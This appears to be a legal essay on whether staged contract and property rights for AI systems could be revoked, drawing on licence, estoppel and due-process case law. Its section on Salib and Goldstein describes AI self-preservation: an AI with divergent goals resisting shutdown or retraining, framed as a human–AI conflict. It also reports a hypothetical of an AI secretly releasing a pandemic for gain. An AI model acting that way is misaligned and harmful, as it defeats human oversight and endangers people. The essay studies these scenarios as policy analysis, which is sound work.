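# Revocable Licence or Vested Property Right: Could Early Economic Rights for AI Systems Be Lawfully Withdrawn?

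## What is a staged AI entitlement, and why does its legal form matter?

A staged AI entitlement is a legal power or right that a government gives to artificial intelligence (AI) systems in steps, each of which it intends to be able to reverse. A first step might let some AI systems make contracts in their own name and own a limited amount of property. The government would withdraw it if it went badly, and could take a larger step if it went well. No AI system holds such an entitlement today, so how a court would handle a withdrawal is not settled law and has to be inferred from cases about other things, such as business permits and corporate charters.

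Whether a step is really reversible depends a good deal on its legal form. Governments can usually revoke a bare permission more easily than they can take away property. Many entitlements fall between the two, such as a fixed-term permit that the government can revoke only for a stated reason.

### How the law treats AI systems now

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, surveyed the law on AI and found that AI systems counted as objects wherever the law had settled the question. If a self-driving car injures someone, the court looks for a responsible person, such as the driver or the manufacturer, because the car has no legal duties. In lawsuits over harm from Character.AI's chatbots, the parties dispute whether the company or the user is responsible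 for a chatbot's words, but nobody suggests that the chatbot is.

AI systems already conclude trades and negotiate contracts. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law in the United States, validates those deals without treating the software as a person. The deals bind whoever uses the software. An AI system cannot make a bargain for itself and keep the proceeds.

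### The case for letting AI systems trade

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are civil suits for wrongs such as fraud or damage to property. The aim of their article, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), is human safety, and its argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious. The argument concerns systems that are at least as capable as people, can carry out long plans and have different goals from their makers.

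Under present law a company owns its AI system and will switch off or retrain one whose goals diverge too far. A system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The system therefore has reason to resist, and humans who foresee resistance have reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. They think a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either. Whatever the AI gained from that right, humans would lose, so they would be tempted to go back on it as the stakes rose, and the AI would know that.

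Trade is different because both sides gain from it. In the article's numerical example, a side that destroys the other gets 10 if it alone attacks, and each side gets 2 if both attack. Each round of honest trade adds 4 to each side's total, so it takes three rounds, worth 12, to exceed the 10 from attacking alone. The numbers are schematic, and Salib and Goldstein kept them small so that three rounds would be enough. The expectation of more trade gives each side a reason not to attack. But mutual attack remains a stable outcome of the game, so each side still needs some assurance that the other won't attack.

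Contract rights alone would not be enough, because an AI that could not keep what it earned would have little reason to bargain. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant property and tort rights as well. Corporations already have all of these rights. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy, and they take no firm position on political rights.

The rights Salib and Goldstein propose are conditional, which connects their proposal to staging. They suggest that the law could make continued recognition of an AI's contracts, property and tort claims depend on the AI not using its resources to become better able to harm people. An AI might have a duty not to improve its own capabilities without human oversight, and not to buy weapons or political influence. It might also have to log how it uses computing power and give regulators copies of its weights,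 the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Penalties would depend on how useful a breach was to an AI seeking power, since the breach may not have done any harm yet. One penalty would be exclusion from certain transactions, which they compare to a crooked attorney losing his licence.

The condition covers more than that comparison suggests. A disbarred attorney can no longer practise but keeps the house he bought with his fees. A rule that ends recognition of an AI's property and contracts would also affect what the AI had already bought and the contracts it had already made. The law treats these two kinds of withdrawal very differently.

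Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late. This is partly because humans would give something up by granting rights early, which would make the grant a credible signal of peaceful intent. They accept that an early grant might also create a "point of no return".

Much depends on whether AI systems would keep to the conditions. Barnett's (2024) Effective Altruism Forum post, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports Salib and Goldstein's idea. In the comments, he argues that an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to produce paperclips would get more of them by buying and making them lawfully than by stealing, which would risk deactivation. Steven Byrnes replied that moving the legal line does not remove the incentive to cross it. In his example, an AI tied to a contract with slow human partners could double its expected wealth if the humans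 fell ill, so it secretly releases a pandemic, despite a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Barnett thinks well-drawn rules would leave most AI systems with no compelling reason to do such things. If Byrnes is nearer the truth, some holders will break their conditions, and the power to withdraw their entitlements has to work when used.

### Who opposes AI personhood

Others object to giving AI systems any legal personhood, meaning the ability to hold legal rights and obligations. Brakel (2026) makes this case in *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. He was responding in part to Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who outlined the idea of "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Brakel's main worry is loss of human control. He also expects firms to set up AI entities to take risks the firms would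 not take themselves, and then to let those entities fail. Unlike a river or a corporation, an AI system can become thousands of near-identical copies overnight. And nobody knows whether a fine, or the threat of being switched off, would deter an AI as punishment deters a person. The public seems to agree with him. In a June 2026 poll he cites, 77 per cent of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Several US states have moved to prohibit AI personhood.

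Chesterman similarly argues, on more legal grounds, that most states could grant AI systems legal personality but are not required to and, for now, should not. If an autonomous vehicle were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell a crash victim to sue the vehicle, which would be pointless if the vehicle owned nothing.

This last objection is somewhat weaker against an AI that holds assets, though an AI with $2 million can still do $200 million of damage. Chesterman also observes that the circle of legal personality widens slowly but "rarely shrinks", which is a harder problem for a staged scheme. If that holds for AI, staging would work as a legal ratchet, making an entitlement easier to grant or enlarge than to withdraw.

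### Proposals for graduated status

Several writers look for a legal status for AI systems between full personhood and none. Most say more about what to grant than about how to withdraw it.

Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that society can assemble differently for different entities. For an autonomous agent with a goal, they suggest a "Chartered Autonomous Entity", with rights to perpetuity, property and contract, and duties that include keeping to its mandate and being transparent. They also suggest Temporary Autonomous Entities. The two designs have opposite implications for withdrawal, because a temporary entity has its end built in, while a right to perpetuity would give its holder an argument against any ending.

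According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Examining Batenka's [sic] Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, Florida State University law professor Nadia Banteka argues in her chapter "AI Personhood on a Sliding Scale" that more autonomous AI systems should have fewer rights. This reverses the usual scale, which she says would let developers use their most autonomous products to shield themselves from liability. Her scale seems to need withdrawal more than any other, because an AI system that grew more autonomous after registration would have to lose rights it already held. The post does not cover how that would happen.

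Alexander and colleagues distinguish persons that the law creates, such as corporations, from persons that it only recognises, such as human beings. The law can dissolve the persons it creates, but international law leaves a state very little room to revoke its recognition of the others. Alexander and colleagues deny that an entity can move from the first kind to the second. A government could therefore run several reversible stages of corporate-style status and then make a grant it could hardly ever take back, by recognising an AI system as a person in its own right. They tentatively favour recognition, the least reversible option, for some advanced future systems, but would leave current systems as objects.

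The most concrete exit plan is in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026). Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs a project on AI rights, proposes two linked companies. An AI system runs the day-to-day business of an operating company, which can make contracts and hold assets. A holding company controlled by a natural person owns the operating company, bears ultimate liability, and can veto its decisions or shut it down. A pilot based on a Cypriot limited company is in development.

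Brensing lists events that would trigger immediate suspension, including crime, prohibited activities, security breaches and unexplained departures from the company's stated purpose. Others, such as persistent lack of revenue, would lead to a review. On dissolution, the holding company takes direct control, discloses the operating company's affairs and distributes what is left according to the stated purpose. The list doesn't include an order for paying creditors, so ordinary company law would presumably apply. Brensing concedes that withdrawal has real transaction costs, because by then there will be contracts, property claims and precedents. His structure may also make withdrawal politically harder, because half of net profits would go to research, legal initiatives and advocacy, including advocacy for the recognition of artificial entities.

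In this design, a private owner takes back control of its own subsidiary and the state withdraws nothing, so most of the constitutional limits on government do not apply. They would apply if the state itself had granted the power to make contracts and own property.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a registry in which every obligation attaches to a legal person and an AI agent set up to act on its own behalf cannot register. An agent that has become detached from its human or corporate principal loses its authority when its credential expires. This avoids the difficulty of withdrawing an AI's own rights, because the agent was only ever acting for someone else.

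### The basic legal terms

Six terms carry most of the argument about withdrawal. The meanings below are simplified, and courts have refined all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Permission to do what would otherwise be unlawful or legally ineffective, without a transfer of property | A driver parks on a neighbour's drive because the neighbour said yes. The driver owns no part of the drive. |
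| Property right | A right over a thing that holds against people in general, including whoever sold or gave it | The owner of a bicycle can demand it back from anyone who takes it, even the shop that sold it. |
| Vested right | A right so complete that later law cannot remove it without meeting a constitutional or statutory test | A worker has served the years that her pension plan requires. She keeps the pension she has earned if the plan later closes. |
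| Reliance interest | What someone stands to lose because they acted on the expectation that a rule or permission would continue | A cook buys a van because the city allows food trucks in the square. Then the city changes the rule. |
| Taking | Government acquisition of private property, or regulation equivalent to it, for which the US Constitution requires just compensation | A highway department needs a strip of someone's garden to widen a road, and pays for it. |
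| Due process | The constitutional requirement of fair procedure before government deprives a person of life, liberty or property | A public school tells a pupil what it accuses her of, and hears her answer, before it suspends her. |

The terms overlap in practice. A permission can become more than a permission once its holder has spent money relying on it, and a government may owe someone a hearing without owing them any payment. A reliance interest is a loss that the law may or may not protect, so although the cook with the van has lost something, the city does not necessarily have to compensate them.

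### The example permit

An invented case helps to keep these ideas apart. No legislature has passed the statute that follows, and the figures are made up.

Suppose that a statute lets a registered AI agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, make contracts and hold up to $5 million for three years. The government may revoke the permit if the agent breaches any of a list of conditions. After 18 months the agent has:

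- $2 million in cash;
- $600,000 of computing time, which it has paid for in advance and not yet used;
- equipment that serves as security for a $400,000 loan.

The government now wants to end this permit, the example permit.

The government's power to end the permit depends on its reason. If the agent has broken a listed condition, the statute provides for revocation, and the argument will be about proof and procedure. If the government has changed its mind even though the agent has broken no condition, it needs another source of legal power. In either case, "ending the permit" can mean several things.

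The legal form of the permit matters most to whether the government may end the agent's capacity. Capacity is the legal power to make contracts, own things and sue, as distinct from whatever the agent has acquired by using that power. If the permit is a licence, the government may have to do little more than follow a fair procedure to end it. If the permit is itself a vested right, the remaining 18 months in some sense belong to the agent, and the government may have to justify cutting them short or pay for them.

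Ending an AI agent's legal capacity would not by itself settle who owns its holdings, meaning the money, goods and contract claims it acquired while the capacity lasted. A state that suspends a driving licence does not become the owner of the car, and by the same reasoning the end of the permit would not give the government the agent's $2 million. But the suspended driver is still a person who can own a car, whereas an agent without capacity becomes an object again and cannot own anything. A dissolved company is perhaps a closer parallel, but what remains after its debts are paid usually goes to its shareholders, and the agent has none. Unless the statute names a recipient, the developer might claim the money as the agent's owner, and the state might claim it as ownerless property.

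Ending the agent's capacity also affects the people it dealt with. The lender advanced $400,000 against the equipment. The computing provider holds $600,000 for a service it still owes, and it may not know who is now entitled to that service. There may also be customers who have paid for unfinished work. None of these people broke a condition of the permit, and a government entitled to end the agent's capacity might still have no right to cancel what the agent owes them. The agent in the example has enough cash to repay the lender five times over, but if its capacity ends overnight, nobody has authority to make the payment unless the statute has appointed someone.

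## When can a private licence be taken back?

The example permit is invented, but companies already let AI agents use accounts, spending budgets and computing time. If a company takes one of these back, the ordinary law of licences and contracts governs the dispute, and most of that law comes from cases about land. By default, an owner may withdraw a bare permission at any time. A payment, a connected property right or money spent in reliance on it can change the result, although courts disagree about how much.

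### Permission without property

The usual definition of a licence comes from Thomas v Sorrell (1673), an English case about whether the Crown could exempt the Vintners' Company from statutes on the sale of wine. Chief Justice Vaughan wrote that a licence passes no interest in property and "only makes an action lawful, which without it had been unlawful" (quoted in legalguide.ie's *Licences General*).

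His example was permission to hunt in another man's park. The permission means the hunter is not trespassing, but it gives him no ownership of the park. If the owner also lets him carry the deer home, that is a grant, which transfers ownership of the deer. Permission to burn the owner's firewood is only a licence, even though burning destroys the wood.

Permission to run an AI model is rather like permission to burn someone else's firewood. The user consumes machine time and electricity but doesn't come to own any part of the data centre. If the terms also let her keep the report that the model writes, the report is more like a deer that a hunter has permission to kill and keep, and ending her access would not by itself take the report back.

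### What a ticket buys

In Wood v Leadbitter (1845), Wood bought a one-guinea ticket to the grandstand at the Doncaster races. The steward, Lord Eglintoun, ordered him to leave because of alleged malpractice on an earlier occasion, and did not return the guinea. Wood refused, and a police officer removed him by force. He sued the officer for assault and false imprisonment, and lost. The court held that a right to stay on someone else's land could be granted only by deed, a formal document under seal. Wood's ticket was not a deed, so it gave him only a licence, which could be revoked even though he had paid for it. The court left open whether he could sue for breach of contract, but such a claim would have been only for damages.

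Seventy years later, in *Hurst v Picture Theatres Ltd* (1915), Hurst paid sixpence for a cinema seat, but a doorkeeper lifted him out of it because the staff wrongly believed he had not paid. A jury awarded him £150 for the assault and the indignity, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. Lord Justice Buckley reasoned that the ticket granted a right to see the whole show, and that the cinema could not defeat this grant by revoking the permission to enter. He also found an implied promise not to revoke that permission until the show was over. The lack of a deed no longer mattered, because the Judicature Acts of the 1870s had required all courts to apply equity, a body of rules that would enforce such a bargain without one. Hurst did not get his seat back, but he recovered far more than the ticket price because removing him was a wrong in itself.

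A licence with no fixed end is easier to withdraw. In *Winter Garden Theatre (London) Ltd v Millennium Productions Ltd* (1948), a production company had the use of a London theatre for six months, with an option to stay for six more and then continue at a weekly rate. The contract did not mention how the owner could end the licence. After more than a year, the owner gave a month's notice, although the company had broken no term and had just engaged performers for a new play. The House of Lords held that the licence was not perpetual and that the owner could end it on reasonable notice. The company had not shown that a month was too short, so it had to leave. Viscount Simon approved of Hurst's case and said that courts should no longer treat Wood's as an authority. In *Verrall v Great Yarmouth Borough Council* (1980), the Court of Appeal accepted that a court could order an owner to honour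 a contractual licence if damages would not be an adequate remedy.

American law stayed closer to Wood's case. In Marrone v Washington Jockey Club (1913), a racecourse refused entry to a ticket-holder it accused of drugging a horse, and he sued for trespass. Justice Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court, held that the ticket was a contract and created no property interest in the racecourse. Marrone could sue only for breach of contract, so his trespass claim failed.

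A business that has paid for a year of computing time would probably have a contract claim in either country if the provider cut it off early without a right to do so. The English cases give the business a somewhat better chance of a court order to keep the service running.

### Licences coupled with an interest

Even the judges in Wood's case accepted that an owner could not revoke a licence coupled with an interest, which is a licence that someone needs to reach their own property. They pointed to Wood v Manley, in which a landlord had seized a tenant's hay for unpaid rent and sold it. The conditions of sale, which the tenant accepted, let the buyer leave the hay on the farm until Lady Day (25 March) and come and go to collect it. The tenant then locked the gate, and the buyer broke it open. The court held that the buyer was entitled to, because the hay was his and the permission to fetch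 it came with the sale.

The nearest equivalent for an online platform is an account that holds a customer's files. The platform might be free to stop her using the service but still have to let her retrieve the files. The comparison is imperfect because the law is less clear about who owns data than who owns hay, and her claim might have to rest on copyright or the platform's terms.

Mere licensees also get some time to leave. In *Minister of Health v Bellotti* (1944), the British government gave wartime evacuees from Gibraltar a week's notice to leave requisitioned flats. The Court of Appeal held that a licensee was entitled to a reasonable time to leave and remove his possessions, and that a week was too short. A period for exporting data would serve the same purpose when an account is closed.

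None of this helps an AI agent without legal capacity, since the balance in "its" account belongs to a person or a company.

### Licences that become irrevocable through spending

The second exception protects people who have spent money relying on a licence. It is based on estoppel, a rule that stops someone from going back on a position after another person has reasonably relied on it.

In *Rerick v. Kern* (1826), a Pennsylvania mill owner had oral permission to divert a stream to his mill, and paid for the works. According to a later opinion on cite.case.law, the licensor then tried to revoke the permission and tore the structure down, and the court awarded the mill owner damages. Gibson reasoned in his opinion that a licence the holder cannot use without first spending money may become an enforceable agreement once he has spent it. Damages alone could be a poor remedy, because a $10,000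 investment might be at the mercy of "an obstinate man who is not worth as many cents". Unless the parties had restricted it, the right would last as long as the thing it served, which for a sawmill usually meant until the timber ran out.

California's Supreme Court followed this reasoning eighty years later. Stoner had let his neighbours dig an irrigation ditch across his land, and they spent more than $7,000 on it. A year after they began, he told them the permission was over. In *Stoner v. Zucker*, Henshaw (1906) let the neighbours keep using the ditch for as long as they needed it for irrigation, and said most courts took the same view. He rejected the argument that anyone who accepts a licence knows the owner can revoke it, so an owner who does so has deceived nobody.

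In 1938 a Mr Dalton let his neighbours, the Henrys, drive over a strip of his land, and they built a two-car garage that depended on it. When they wanted to sell the house in 1956, they asked him for an easement, which is a lasting right to use someone else's land for a particular purpose, and he refused. In 1957 his widow threatened to withdraw the permission. The Henrys asked the court for a permanent right and lost. Powers (1959), in *Henry v. Dalton*, thought it no hardship to expect people in their position to ask for a written easement before building, and to weigh the risk if the neighbour refused. Rhode Island's Supreme Court later called it the minority view that such permission can be withdrawn even after the neighbour has built in reliance on it.

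The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes influential summaries of the law, sided with the people who spend the money. Section 2.10 of its Restatement (Third) of Property: Servitudes, published in 2000, concerns servitudes, which are binding rights over land such as easements. Justia's *Kienzle v. Myers* quotes the opening of the rule. An owner cannot deny a servitude if:

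- the owner let someone use the land when it was reasonable to foresee that the user would substantially change position, believing that the permission would not be revoked;
- the user did so, and the belief was reasonable;
- recognising a servitude is the only way to avoid injustice.

A restatement does not bind a court until that court adopts it, and Scarpato (2013) uses this one as an example of how much a restatement can change the law. Ohio courts have applied the section. According to Lexplug's *McCumbers v. Puckett*, one of them recognised an easement over a driveway because the landowner had helped build the neighbour's garage that depended on it. The landowner had not misled anyone, and the court did not require that he had.

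English courts reach similar results through proprietary estoppel, which protects people who rely on an expectation of rights in property. In Inwards v Baker (1965), a father suggested that his son build a bungalow on the father's land, and the son did. The father died and left the land to other people, whose trustees tried to evict the son. The Court of Appeal let him stay for as long as he wished, although he never became the owner.

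### A business built on an AI's computing budget

Suppose a developer lets its AI agent use up to $20,000 of computing time a month. The agent starts planning deliveries for a woman who supplies flowers to hotels. She spends $150,000 on software that works only with the agent and drops her previous planning service. After 14 months, the developer cuts the agent's budget to zero.

The agent cannot claim estoppel because it has no capacity to sue and, strictly speaking, never had a licence. A licence permits an act that would otherwise be unlawful, and software has no legal duties to breach. The developer was running its own program, and the budget was a setting it could change. If the law gave the agent capacity, as the example permit would, the agent could be a licensee and its own spending might count towards estoppel.

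The florist can sue, since she is a legal person and the money was hers. But her claim is harder because the developer gave the budget to the agent. In the cases about the mill, the ditch and the bungalow, the person who spent the money also had the permission. She would have to show that the developer, directly or through the agent, led her to expect the service to continue.

Her best claim would be in contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act treats an automated deal as binding on whoever uses the software, so the agent's promise of two years' service could well bind the developer. Cutting the budget would not release the developer from that promise, and she could claim damages if the service stopped.

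Without such a promise, much would depend on what the developer knew. Lexplug's *Monroe Bowling Lanes v. Woodsfield Livestock Sales* describes an Ohio case about permission to connect to a neighbour's water line. The court's rule covered owners who knowingly let someone spend substantial sums in reasonable reliance on a licence, especially if the owner benefited too. A developer that helped the florist install her software and took a share of her revenue would come close to fitting that rule, but one that saw only a monthly total of computing time would have had little reason to foresee her losses.

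Her decision to drop the old planning service might count in addition to the $150,000. Lexplug's *Kienzle v. Myers* explains that, in a case about a sewer connection that had lasted 25 years, the court counted a homeowner's loss of control over her own sewer access as well as the cost of the pipe.

### How far the land cases carry over

The contract cases apply fairly well to accounts and computing. Wood lost because he had no deed, but buying computing time doesn't require one. A court would start with what the parties agreed, as the House of Lords did in the theatre case.

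The estoppel cases apply less well here. Section 2.10 creates rights over land, and a customer cannot have an easement over a server. In the United States, the florist would more likely rely on promissory estoppel, which can make a promise enforceable because someone reasonably relied on it. She would need a promise, and a developer that merely let her carry on might not have made one. In England, promissory estoppel generally works only as a defence and proprietary estoppel mostly concerns land, so a florist without a contract might have no claim.

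The customer would also find it harder to get a court order letting her keep using the model. Stoner only had to leave the ditch alone, but the developer would have to keep machines running, pay for electricity and maintain the model. Courts are reluctant to order anyone to provide a continuing service. Damages are usually enough if the customer can buy computing time elsewhere, but they might not be if her business depends on a model that only one developer can supply.

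Even a sympathetic court would probably not keep the budget going indefinitely. In Vermont, according to DRM's *Avoid Unintended Consequences by Documenting Licensing Agreements*, an irrevocable licence lasts only as long as needed to protect the holder's investment. For the florist, that might mean the time she needs to move to another supplier. *The Canadian Pacific Railway Company v The King* (1931) supports a similar result for contractual licences. The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, said that a licensee might have obligations to others that it could not meet if the licence were suddenly revoked. Such a licensee was entitled to "breathing space" to make other arrangements. The florist is in much the same position because she has hotels waiting for flowers.

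### Does "revocable at any time" settle it?

If the florist's contract clearly said that the developer could withdraw the service at any time, most of these claims would fail. Gibson's rule about how long a right lasts applied only if the parties had not restricted it. The theatre company got reasonable notice because its contract had no term on withdrawal. Under section 2.10, the florist would have to show that she reasonably believed the permission would continue, which is hard if she agreed that it could end at any time.

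Older American law treated express limits in the same way. According to Chest of Books' *Licenses Part 5*, a landowner who gave a licence for only one year could revoke it after that year, however much the licensee had spent. Vague wording may not help the licensee either. Under Willow Tex v Dimacopoulos, a 1986 decision of New York's highest court quoted in H2O's *Irrevocable Licenses*, any ambiguity about whether a right over land is permanent is a sign that it is a revocable licence.

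But the wording does not always decide the matter. In Irish Shell v John Costello Ltd (1981), an Irish court found that a petrol company's "licence" to use a filling station was a tenancy, because the occupier had exclusive possession and ran the whole business there. A developer might similarly be unable to rely on its standard terms if it later assured the florist that the service would last two years, to induce her to invest in it. A term that appears only in the developer's instructions to the agent would not bind the florist, because she never agreed to it, but it would not give her a promise to enforce either.

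A licence that can be revoked "at any time" may still require a notice period. The Canadian Pacific licence was revocable, but the Privy Council still thought that a licensee could need time to rearrange its affairs. Adding "and without notice" would probably remove that protection. A developer that wants to be able to stop an agent quickly and still attract customers could promise them a short fixed notice period. If the contract doesn't mention notice, a court may have to decide how much was reasonable.

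## Must an agency hold a hearing before it revokes a licence?

A company that cuts an AI agent's budget mainly has to comply with contract and property law. A government agency that revokes a permit must also respect due process, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires of the federal government and the Fourteenth of the states.

Roughly, an agency must offer some kind of hearing before it finally revokes a licence that it may revoke only for stated reasons. If it may revoke the licence whenever it likes, it usually owes no hearing. Due process governs how the government decides, so an agency that holds a fair hearing and proves its case can still revoke the licence. Applying the cases to the example permit means assuming that an AI agent would count as a "person" with this protection, which is a separate question.

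### How licences came to count as property

Until the 1960s, American courts often distinguished rights, such as ownership of a house, from privileges, such as a government job or a licence. Because the government did not have to grant a privilege, it could withdraw one without a hearing.

Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, argued in a 1964 article called "The New Property" that the law should protect what people received from government in much the way it protected land and houses. He pointed out that government was handing out a growing share of the things people lived on, such as public jobs, pensions, taxi licences and television channels. If it could withdraw these at will, it had a lot of power over the people who depended on them.

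The Supreme Court drew on his work in Goldberg v Kelly (1970), a case about New York residents whose welfare payments the city had stopped. Justice Brennan wrote that welfare was a statutory entitlement for anyone who qualified, and more like property than a gift. The Court held that the city had to hold a hearing before it stopped paying. The encyclopaedia article *Entitlement* describes the Court's rejection of the old privilege argument as unnecessary to the decision, but later cases soon relied on that rejection.

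The following year, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. Burson* (1971) extended similar protection to driving licences. Paul Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. *The Supreme Court of the United States, 1970-1971*, a review of the Court's term, reports that a five-year-old girl rode into the side of his car and her parents claimed damages. Bell had no insurance, so Georgia would suspend his licence unless he put up security for the claim. He could have a hearing first, but the officials would not consider whether the accident was his fault. The Court held that they had to, because a licence may become essential to earning a living once someone has it.

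The test that courts still use comes from *Board of Regents of State Colleges v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught political science at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year appointment. The university declined to rehire him for a second year and gave no reason. He sued for a statement of reasons and a hearing, and lost. Justice Stewart wrote that to have a property interest in a benefit, a person must have "a legitimate claim ..."; needing or hoping for it is not enough. Such claims come from sources such as state statutes, contracts and shared understandings, not from the Constitution itself. Roth's appointment entitled him to work only until 30 June 1969.

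### Why discretion matters

Under this test, a lot depends on the reasons for which an official may end the benefit. In Barry v Barchi (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer's licence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the licence was property because New York law let officials suspend it only if they proved certain facts, for example that the trainer had negligently let someone drug a horse.

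Nobody has an entitlement to a benefit that officials may give or refuse as they see fit. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), even though the Colorado statute on enforcing restraining orders used the seemingly mandatory words "shall arrest". Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, who took their three daughters. She called the police repeatedly that night, but they did almost nothing, and he murdered the girls. The Court held that she had no property interest in enforcement, because police have traditionally had discretion under statutes worded like that and this one gave her no personal right to demand an arrest.

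The example permit is much closer to Barchi's licence, because the government may revoke it only for breach of a listed condition. The agent therefore has a good claim to the remaining 18 months. If the statute let the agency revoke the permit at will, the agent would probably have no property interest in keeping it, but would still have one in its $2 million.

The designers of a cautious trial may think of it as probation and still create the protected interest they hoped to avoid. Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's rights depend on its fulfilling certain duties, and Brensing lists events that would lead to suspension. A legislature might put a similar list in a statute to show the public that it can act if things go wrong. But if those are the only grounds for revocation, the AI is entitled to keep its permit until the agency proves one of them.

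Wisconsin's rules for new university teachers show how a state can run a probationary period without creating a property right. Teachers worked on one-year appointments for their first four years. The university had no standards for deciding whom to rehire and did not have to give reasons. A legislature could write AI permits the same way, with short terms and no criteria for renewal.

Adding "or at the agency's discretion" to a list of grounds might not free the agency from having to hold a hearing. In Roth's case, the Court discussed a 1926 dispute over who could practise before the federal Board of Tax Appeals. The Board had published eligibility rules but kept discretion to refuse anyone. Chief Justice Taft wrote that the rules gave an applicant an interest in practising, and that the Board could use its discretion only after a fair investigation, with notice and a hearing. Castle Rock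 favours the agency, because the Court there treated official discretion as ruling out an entitlement. A legislature that wants to avoid hearings would be safer stating that the agency may revoke for reasons not on the list and need not explain its decision.

An agency's practices can matter as much as the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court decided Perry v Sindermann on the same day as Roth's case. The teacher in Perry had worked in a state college system for ten years without formal tenure, and the Court held that he should have a chance to prove that the college had an unwritten tenure system. If an agency renewed every AI permit for ten years and told developers they could count on renewal, the developers might have a similar claim.

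An agency may also have to offer a hearing if it makes a damaging accusation when it revokes an at-will permit, because due process protects liberty as well as property. Roth might have been entitled to a hearing if the university had accused him of dishonesty or barred him from teaching at any other state university. An agency that withdrew an AI agent's at-will permit and announced that the agent had defrauded its customers might have to let someone answer the charge. The agency could refuse to restore the permit even if the answer was convincing. The agent's developer has a good name to protect, but it is unclear whether the agent itself does.

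### Can the statute rule out a hearing?

Congress might list the grounds for revocation and add that the agent will get no hearing. Justice Rehnquist defended this kind of arrangement in Arnett v Kennedy (1974), a case about a dismissed federal employee. He thought that an employee whose job security came from a statute had to take "the bitter with the sweet" and accept the statute's dismissal procedure too. Only two other justices joined his opinion. New York officials made a similar argument in Barchi's case, and Justice Brennan remarked that the majority did not mention it.

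The Court rejected the argument outright in Cleveland Board of Education v Loudermill (1985). James Loudermill, a security guard, had written on his job application that he had no felony convictions. The school board discovered a conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty without hearing his side. Ohio law allowed dismissal only for cause, but let him appeal only afterwards. The Court held that Ohio could choose whether to make his job secure, but once it had done so, the Constitution determined what procedure it had to follow to dismiss him. Before dismissing him, the board should have told him the charge, explained the evidence and let him reply. His reply could have mattered, because he said he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanour.

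Congress could likewise make AI permits revocable at will, but if it made them revocable only for cause, it could not also let an agency revoke them without a fair procedure.

### How much of a hearing?

A "hearing" can be anything from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial, which is what Goldberg required for welfare recipients. They could bring a lawyer, give evidence in person and question the witnesses against them. An impartial official had to decide based only on the evidence presented at the hearing and give reasons.

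Most people get less than that. Courts decide how much by using the test in Mathews v Eldridge (1976), an opinion that the Social Security Administration reissued as its ruling *SSR 76-23c*. They weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably help;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of extra procedure.

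George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, state officials reviewed reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered. He wrote back to disagree, and they stopped his benefits. He could have had a full hearing later, but a decision would have taken more than a year.

The Court held that the exchange of letters was enough for the time being. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and Eldridge would get back payments if he eventually won. The decision depended mostly on medical reports, which are easier to assess on paper than a witness's honesty. Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and so would paying benefits until each hearing was over. Some evidence suggested that officials made a lot of mistakes, since by one count 58.6 per cent of appealed reconsideration decisions had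 been reversed. But the overall reversal rate was only 3.3 per cent, and claimants could add new medical evidence when they appealed. Justice Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

The private interest in the example permit is substantial, but it isn't a matter of survival, since an AI agent doesn't need income to eat. Without the permit, the agent could default on its loan and might lose its customers for good. If it won its challenge a year later, it might get the permit back but would probably get no compensation for the lost business.

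The risk of a mistake depends on which condition the government says the agent breached. If the agent is accused of holding more than $5 million, bank records should settle most of the argument, and an exchange of documents would probably be enough. A hearing at which someone could question the customer would be more useful if the agent is accused of deceiving one, because the dispute may be about what the agent wrote, what it left out and what the customer understood.

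The government has an interest in avoiding the cost of hearings for thousands of agents, though an AI agent could presumably answer a written charge within minutes. The more serious problem is that an agent that learns it is about to lose its permit could move its $2 million abroad before an official has opened its reply.

A court would probably expect the agency to describe the alleged breach, disclose its evidence and consider a reply before it revoked the permit for good. It might also require an oral hearing if the case depended on whose account to believe. It would probably let the agency suspend the permit in the meantime if the matter was urgent.

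### Suspending first and hearing afterwards

The Court has long allowed government to act before holding a hearing, especially in banking. In Fahey v Mallonee (1947), federal officials took control of a California savings and loan association without hearing from it first. The Court accepted this because an institution might lose its credit during an investigation. The association could have its hearing afterwards.

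The Court also thought it wrong for an association created by a statute to challenge that statute's limits. An agency could use the same argument against an AI agent, whose capacity would come entirely from a statute. But after Loudermill, the argument probably wouldn't defeat a claim to a hearing.

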